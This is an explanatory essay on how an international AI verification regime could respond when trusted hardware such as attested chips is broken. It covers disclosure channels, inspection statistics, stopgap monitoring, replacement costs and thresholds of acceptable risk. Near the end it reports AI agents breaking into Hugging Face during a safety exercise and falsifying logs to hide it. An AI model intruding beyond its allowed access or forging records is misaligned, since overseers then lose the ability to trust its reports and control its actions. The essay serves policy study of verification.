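Anyone who builds a verification regime on trusted hardware should expect to learn eventually that the hardware can be broken. Published proposals for AI verification contain plenty of advice on how to prepare for that discovery but much less on how to respond to it. The record of seals helps with both, but its lessons for AI chips are inferences that no AI agreement has yet tested.

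### What published proposals recommend before a break

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers first build prototypes and try them in pilot programmes. The best available attackers, perhaps intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition, would then try to break the devices before anyone manufactures them in quantity.

Academics in hardware security told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research groups to attack their products. Intel reported that it had internally found all 21 of the hardware flaws discovered in its products in 2024, though it has had some outside reviews. Nvidia had no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with bounties rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws, and a state that wanted to keep a flaw for its own use could easily pay more.

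Testers who attacked devices one at a time would still miss ways to bypass them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods of detecting secret data centres or training runs, and ways to evade those methods. They call for exercises in which testers try to evade a whole regime.

Physical tampering is the least settled problem. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. They add that changes to AI hardware take so long to reach production that research cannot simply react to problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that physical defences are much less suited than other parts of a design to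 formal verification, which proves mathematically that something works as intended.

The most cautious proposal is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It assumes that rival states will never share a chip they both trust. The owner, the verifier and a third party would each supply checking computers from separate supply chains, and no result would leave the room unless all three agreed. Seals and signing keys could help, but would never be the only defence. The few parts that both sides must trust would be simple optical ones, which inspectors could replace with spares at a moment's notice and take to a laboratory.

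Nobody has built this system, and Cankaya asks readers to find its faults. But there is some historical reason to expect little of shared electronics. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

### What the record of seals suggests before a break

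The experience with seals supports early testing. It also suggests measuring how often inspectors miss an attack, which the proposals mostly leave out. Johnston's team could rarely get anyone to pay for such tests. An AI verifier could hide altered servers among ordinary ones and see which ones its inspectors pick out. If they caught five out of five, the verifier could be 95% confident that they catch that kind of alteration more than half the time. For the same confidence in a 95% detection rate, the inspectors would have to catch 59 out of 59. These results would apply only to attacks the testers had thought of.

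Before relying on two measures as separate evidence, the verifier should list everything they share, such as a signing key, a supplier or a type of enclosure.

The regime should also choose and pay for a successor while the first device still works, because a replacement can be slow to arrive, as the IAEA's was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure identities for chips are one to three years away, and that chips that self-destruct when tampered with are one to five years away. A regime that starts only after a break might wait that long for the first new chip.

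Spares are more practical for the verifier's own equipment than for whole data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could manufacture a small amount of corrected hardware for its checking computers, which would cost far less than replacing all of the owner's hardware.

### Does the attack scale?

When trusted hardware is broken, the verifier has to make several decisions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The sequence below is inferred from the record on seals, with some steps taken from published proposals.

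The verifier should first establish what an attacker has to do to each chip, because this determines whether the verifier has weeks or only hours to respond.

| What the attacker needs | How far one success reaches | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone with each server | One server | Watch the doors and inspect servers at random |
| One extracted key, if the verifier keeps no register of chips | Any number of false reports | Accept only registered keys, and look for duplicates |
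| Remote access to the software | Possibly every connected machine | Suspend the attestations until owners install a correction |
| The vendor's root key or control of its factory | Every chip from that vendor | Stop relying on that vendor's attestations |

The verifier should not feel too safe in the first row, because somebody may soon find an easier attack.

How much a small attack matters also depends on the rule. *International Security Applications* observes that a cheater would need to compromise many chips to break a rule on developing AI, but only a few to break some rules on using or modifying it. Twenty altered servers might be a minor problem under a limit on large training runs but a serious breach under a ban on using a model to plan cyberattacks.

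### Which past reports are now doubtful?

The verifier should doubt every report the hardware has produced since someone could first have used the attack, not just those produced after a researcher announced the flaw. That period may start on the day the owner installed the chips. Some of these reports are supported by evidence that does not depend on the broken hardware, and the verifier can check others by rerunning part of the recorded work. It should mark the rest as unconfirmed, but not treat them as evidence of cheating.

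A verifier can rerun old work only if somebody kept the data, but keeping it puts sensitive information at risk. To limit that risk, Baker and colleagues suggest that owners might keep the data for only a short period, perhaps days, when the first checks find nothing wrong. If the verifier then learns of a break two years later, the data needed to recheck the work will be gone. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs about 0.01% as much as processing it, so owners could afford to keep it longer.

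Cankaya's design would retain more data without revealing more to the verifier. Devices on the network would send the verifier a fingerprint of the traffic, and the owner would keep the traffic on its own premises. The verifier could later demand the data behind a random sample of fingerprints, and an owner that could not produce matching data would fail the check. The checking computers could also examine old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to guess which tricks future software will detect. But the owner would have to store secrets for years, and some owners will object. A regime could compromise by keeping a small random sample for a long time and the rest for a few weeks.

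### Who learns of the break, and when?

Researchers who find a flaw in a chip usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish later. That practice could cause trouble between rival states, because the manufacturer would probably be in one of the countries under inspection, and that country's government might learn of the flaw first. The other side would then wonder what that government had done with the flaw before it was published.

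The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance that anyone who finds a flaw reports it to a joint technical body, which tells all of them at the same time. The rule should protect whoever reports a flaw, because people who found flaws in seals sometimes damaged their careers by reporting them.

Inspectors should also secure the existing logs before the verifier makes the announcement, and start a round of unannounced inspections as the news goes out. Otherwise, an owner who has altered servers could restore them within hours of hearing that inspections are coming.

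The public needs to know less than the parties do. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) wants doubts tested "without publishing an evasion manual". A panel that both sides trust, or whose members hold security clearances, would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Daley also asks for agreed assumptions about the attacker, open declarations of who paid for the tests, and independent repetition of the tests. For a broken chip, a useful public notice would give the type of device, the class of attack, the period in doubt and the measures now in place.

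In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might one day carry such a warning. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working in mid-November, just before the two presidents were due to meet again.

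Analysts expect the channel to deal with harm that has already begun. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge names an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country as a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic damage. A newly found flaw in a verification chip has not yet caused harm, so it could fall below either threshold. Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report incidents, and they would need the same for chip flaws.

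The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to use the wider talks to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The declaration that the United States signed with nine partners in November concerns supply-chain security, including the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and China did not sign it. None of these officials and analysts named failed verification hardware as a subject. The detailed terms may be broader, and governments have had little reason to plan for such a failure while no agreement between them depends on the hardware.

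### What can stand in for the hardware?

While the attestations are in doubt, verification has to rely on other measures. The proposals describe most of these measures as permanent parts of a regime, and the suggestion to use them as stopgaps is inferred from how the IAEA treats a doubtful seal.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and cameras at the doors | People taking tools or parts to the servers | Anything done before they arrived |
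| Random inspections | Hardware that someone has added or altered | Inspectors may not recognise it |
| Power measurements | Large undeclared computations | Too coarse for small ones |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Slow to install, and the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Rerunning samples of the work | False accounts of declared work | Needs stored data and cannot reveal undeclared work |
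| Interviews and whistleblowers | Orders to cheat | A small and loyal group may keep quiet |

The response should depend on the kind of attack. If an attacker needs time alone with each server, monitoring the entrances is probably the most cost-effective response, since a data centre has a few entrances but thousands of servers. Cankaya proposes that the verifier continuously record who enters and which devices they touch. This would be useless against an attack that works over the network.

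Interviews and guards could start within days. Power meters would take longer, although Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per server rack would be enough if the parties accept larger errors than with one per chip. Cankaya's target is network taps that technicians can install within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware they monitor.

The stopgaps will also produce false alarms. A mismatch may come from an attempt to cheat, a software bug or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, and Cankaya warns that a cheater could use the innocent causes as excuses. The draft therefore calls for tests to find out which errors are normal, and for an agreed investigation that attributes each mismatch to a fault or to malice. The parties will be more suspicious after the hardware is broken, so it would be better to settle these rules beforehand.

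### An invented case with 100,000 chips

Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 AI chips, and researchers then show that an owner can forge the chips' attestations by altering the servers. If the manufacturer can supply 2,500 corrected chips a week, replacing them all will take 40 weeks.

A forbidden project would not need that long. The project considered earlier, with 2,000 chips running for 60 days, would finish in the ninth week, when nearly 80,000 of the old chips would still be in use. Replacement alone would therefore do little to stop an owner who began cheating at once.

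Inspectors have to cover the gap. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, and an inspection detects tampering with probability *d*, the probability that *n* random inspections find at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × *d*)^*n*.

To reach 95%, the verifier needs about 299 inspections if each one always detects tampering (*d* = 1) and 598 if each detects it half the time (*d* = 0.5). If the method of tampering defeats that kind of inspection (*d* = 0), no number of inspections is enough. The verifier therefore needs a rough estimate of *d* before deciding how many inspectors to send, so the blind trials are worth paying for in advance.

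These figures are correct only if the inspections are independent. Each server holds eight chips, and an owner who alters a server probably affects all eight. Inspectors who checked 299 chips in 38 servers would in effect have made only 38 inspections, and their chance of finding tampering would be about 32%, even if they never missed it in a server they checked. The 299 chips they check therefore have to be in 299 different servers.

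The results of a round of inspections also hold only for the weeks in which it takes place, since the owner might alter a server the day after the inspectors leave. If two inspectors need two hours for each server, 598 inspections take about 2,400 working hours, or 15 people for four weeks. Repeating the round every four weeks would occupy those 15 people until the last chip was replaced. That is feasible, but 15 is not a trivial number when the IAEA has had a core group of about 275 inspectors for the whole world.

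An owner hiding altered servers would replace them last if it chose the order. If the verifier picks the servers at random, an altered one stays in use for 20 weeks on average, and each week's removals give inspectors a new random sample to take apart. The verifier would have to pick them without warning, because an owner with a day's notice could remove whatever it had added.

Smaller violations are much harder to find. If the owner has altered only 0.1% of the chips, the verifier needs roughly ten times as many inspections. A hundred chips may be too few to matter under a limit on large training runs, but they could matter under some rules on how people use a model.

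### Re-key, enclose, replace or stop relying?

Replacing the key is the easiest remedy, and it works if the vendor has fixed the flaw that let someone steal the old one. But if the flaw is in the hardware, an attacker can extract the new key the same way.

Enclosures come next in cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that some tamper-evident methods require new chips, while engineers could apply others to existing chips during a short visit or to the whole data centre. An enclosure added after the break protects a server only from then on, so inspectors have to check each server before enclosing it.

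Replacement is the most thorough remedy and by far the most expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre processors the company shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the 100,000 chips in the invented case would cost $3 billion.

The verifier could also let the owner keep using the chips for ordinary work, but check their attestations as it would any other declaration by the owner. If network taps met Cankaya's cost target, fitting them to the 100,000 chips would cost between $30 million and $300 million. For most rules, this looks like better value than replacing the chips, provided that the taps work and do not share the chips' weakness. Replacement makes more sense where the verifier cannot get the information it needs from outside the chip.

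### When is the remaining risk too great?

A useful test is to assume that every attestation is false and ask whether the other measures would probably catch a serious violation before it was complete. In the invented case, a project on 2,000 chips would occupy 2% of the servers. If inspectors notice an alteration half the time, 299 inspections of randomly chosen servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration. The agreement could continue if inspectors can finish that round, and act on what they find, well within the 60 days.

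The regime probably should not continue unchanged if trials show that inspectors never notice the alteration and the power meters are accurate only to within a few per cent. In that case, nothing in the data centre would be likely to reveal the project in time. Daley similarly argues that a regime gives no warning if it finds a forbidden training run only after the owner has copied the finished model.

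Stopping does not require leaving the agreement. For ambiguous signs of a violation, Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some or all of the computers, and partial penalties. Penalties would be unfair here because a known flaw is not a sign of cheating, but the other steps could still be used. Shutting down 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $1.3 billion over 40 weeks, at the rental price of $2 per chip per hour that Baker and colleagues use in one estimate. A smaller step would be to let the doubtful chips run only work that the verifier can easily rerun.

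No calculation can settle how much risk is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley recalls that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Parties to an AI agreement would find it easier to set the threshold for acceptable risk before a hardware break than during one, when each would know which threshold suited it.

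### Would states accept the substitutes?

After trusted hardware is broken, the verifier asks for more access when trust is lowest. Daley describes how this can become a cycle. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of espionage. A rival could use guards, cameras and power meters in a data centre to learn how fast a country can expand its computing and which sites do military work.

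Better design could reduce the problem. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, and with Cankaya's fingerprints, no plain data would leave the building. There is still little evidence for such designs. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but concedes that this work does not show the same can be done for a whole regime facing a hostile state.

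Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and still conclude that states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort. But they judge that such rules are not verifiable today. If a regime's chips failed tomorrow, it would have to fall back on guards and inspectors, whom some states would refuse. The best precaution is probably to write these emergency measures into the agreement, with limits on where and for how long they apply, so that states know what they are accepting before they sign.

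### Does disclosure help cheats?

Publicly reporting an attack helps some states, because a state that had never thought of the attack could learn that it is possible, which is often the hardest part to find out.

However, keeping a flaw secret protects less than it seems to. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on a copy of the system and use only those that work reliably. The verifier may not be able to keep the flaw secret, since academic researchers found and published the recent attacks on Intel and AMD processors. Secrecy also leaves honest parties relying on evidence that a cheat already knows is worthless.

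Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details of a verification system to public testing and keeping others confidential, so that a cheater has to worry about checks it has never seen. Harack and colleagues also recommend open infrastructure with secret test content. If trusted hardware were broken, the regime would promptly tell all parties which hardware had failed, but the verifier would keep secret which servers it will inspect and what its inspectors will look for.

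### Can a stopgap become permanent?

A verifier that has no incidents in the first few months after a break may conclude that its stopgaps are good enough, although nobody has tested them. The history of seals gives good reason to worry about this, because managers often put off simple remedies or pointed to their other layers of security.

An expiry date would make neglect harder. The parties could agree to accept the doubtful attestations for, say, six months, and to stop then unless new test results justify a renewal. But every renewal would give opponents of the agreement another chance to end it. Daley gives an example from the debate over the nuclear test ban. A state could in principle muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and critics of the ban played up this possibility by choosing assumptions that favored the cheater. The method was real, but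 how practical it was depended on geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. It would be fairer to both sides to require tested evidence from those who want to stop accepting the attestations as well as from those who want to continue.

### What if AI finds flaws faster than factories can replace chips?

The 40-week plan works only if the new chips stay sound for 40 weeks. If someone found an equally serious flaw every 30 weeks, the manufacturer would replace only 75,000 chips before having to start again, and the verifier would never have a fully trustworthy stock.

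AI systems may make this more likely. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. This is weak evidence about flaws in chips, because the agents attacked software and the recent physical attacks on servers still need a person with tools. But attestation depends on a chip's internal software as well as its circuits, and a verifier that relies on logs has reason to worry about agents that forge them.

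Verifiers and manufacturers can use the same AI systems as attackers, and can use them first, to find flaws before a chip is made, when the design is still easy to correct. For chips already in data centres the attacker has the advantage, because finding a flaw may take days, while the factory still delivers only 2,500 chips a week. AI could also weaken whistleblowing, one of the substitutes for trusted hardware. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation, but that automation may reduce the number of people involved in such projects.

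This makes it risky to depend on hardware that takes most of a year to replace. If the parties relied on a few hundred simple devices, kept spares, and had already tested a second design, they could replace all the devices within weeks of a break, even if breaks became common.
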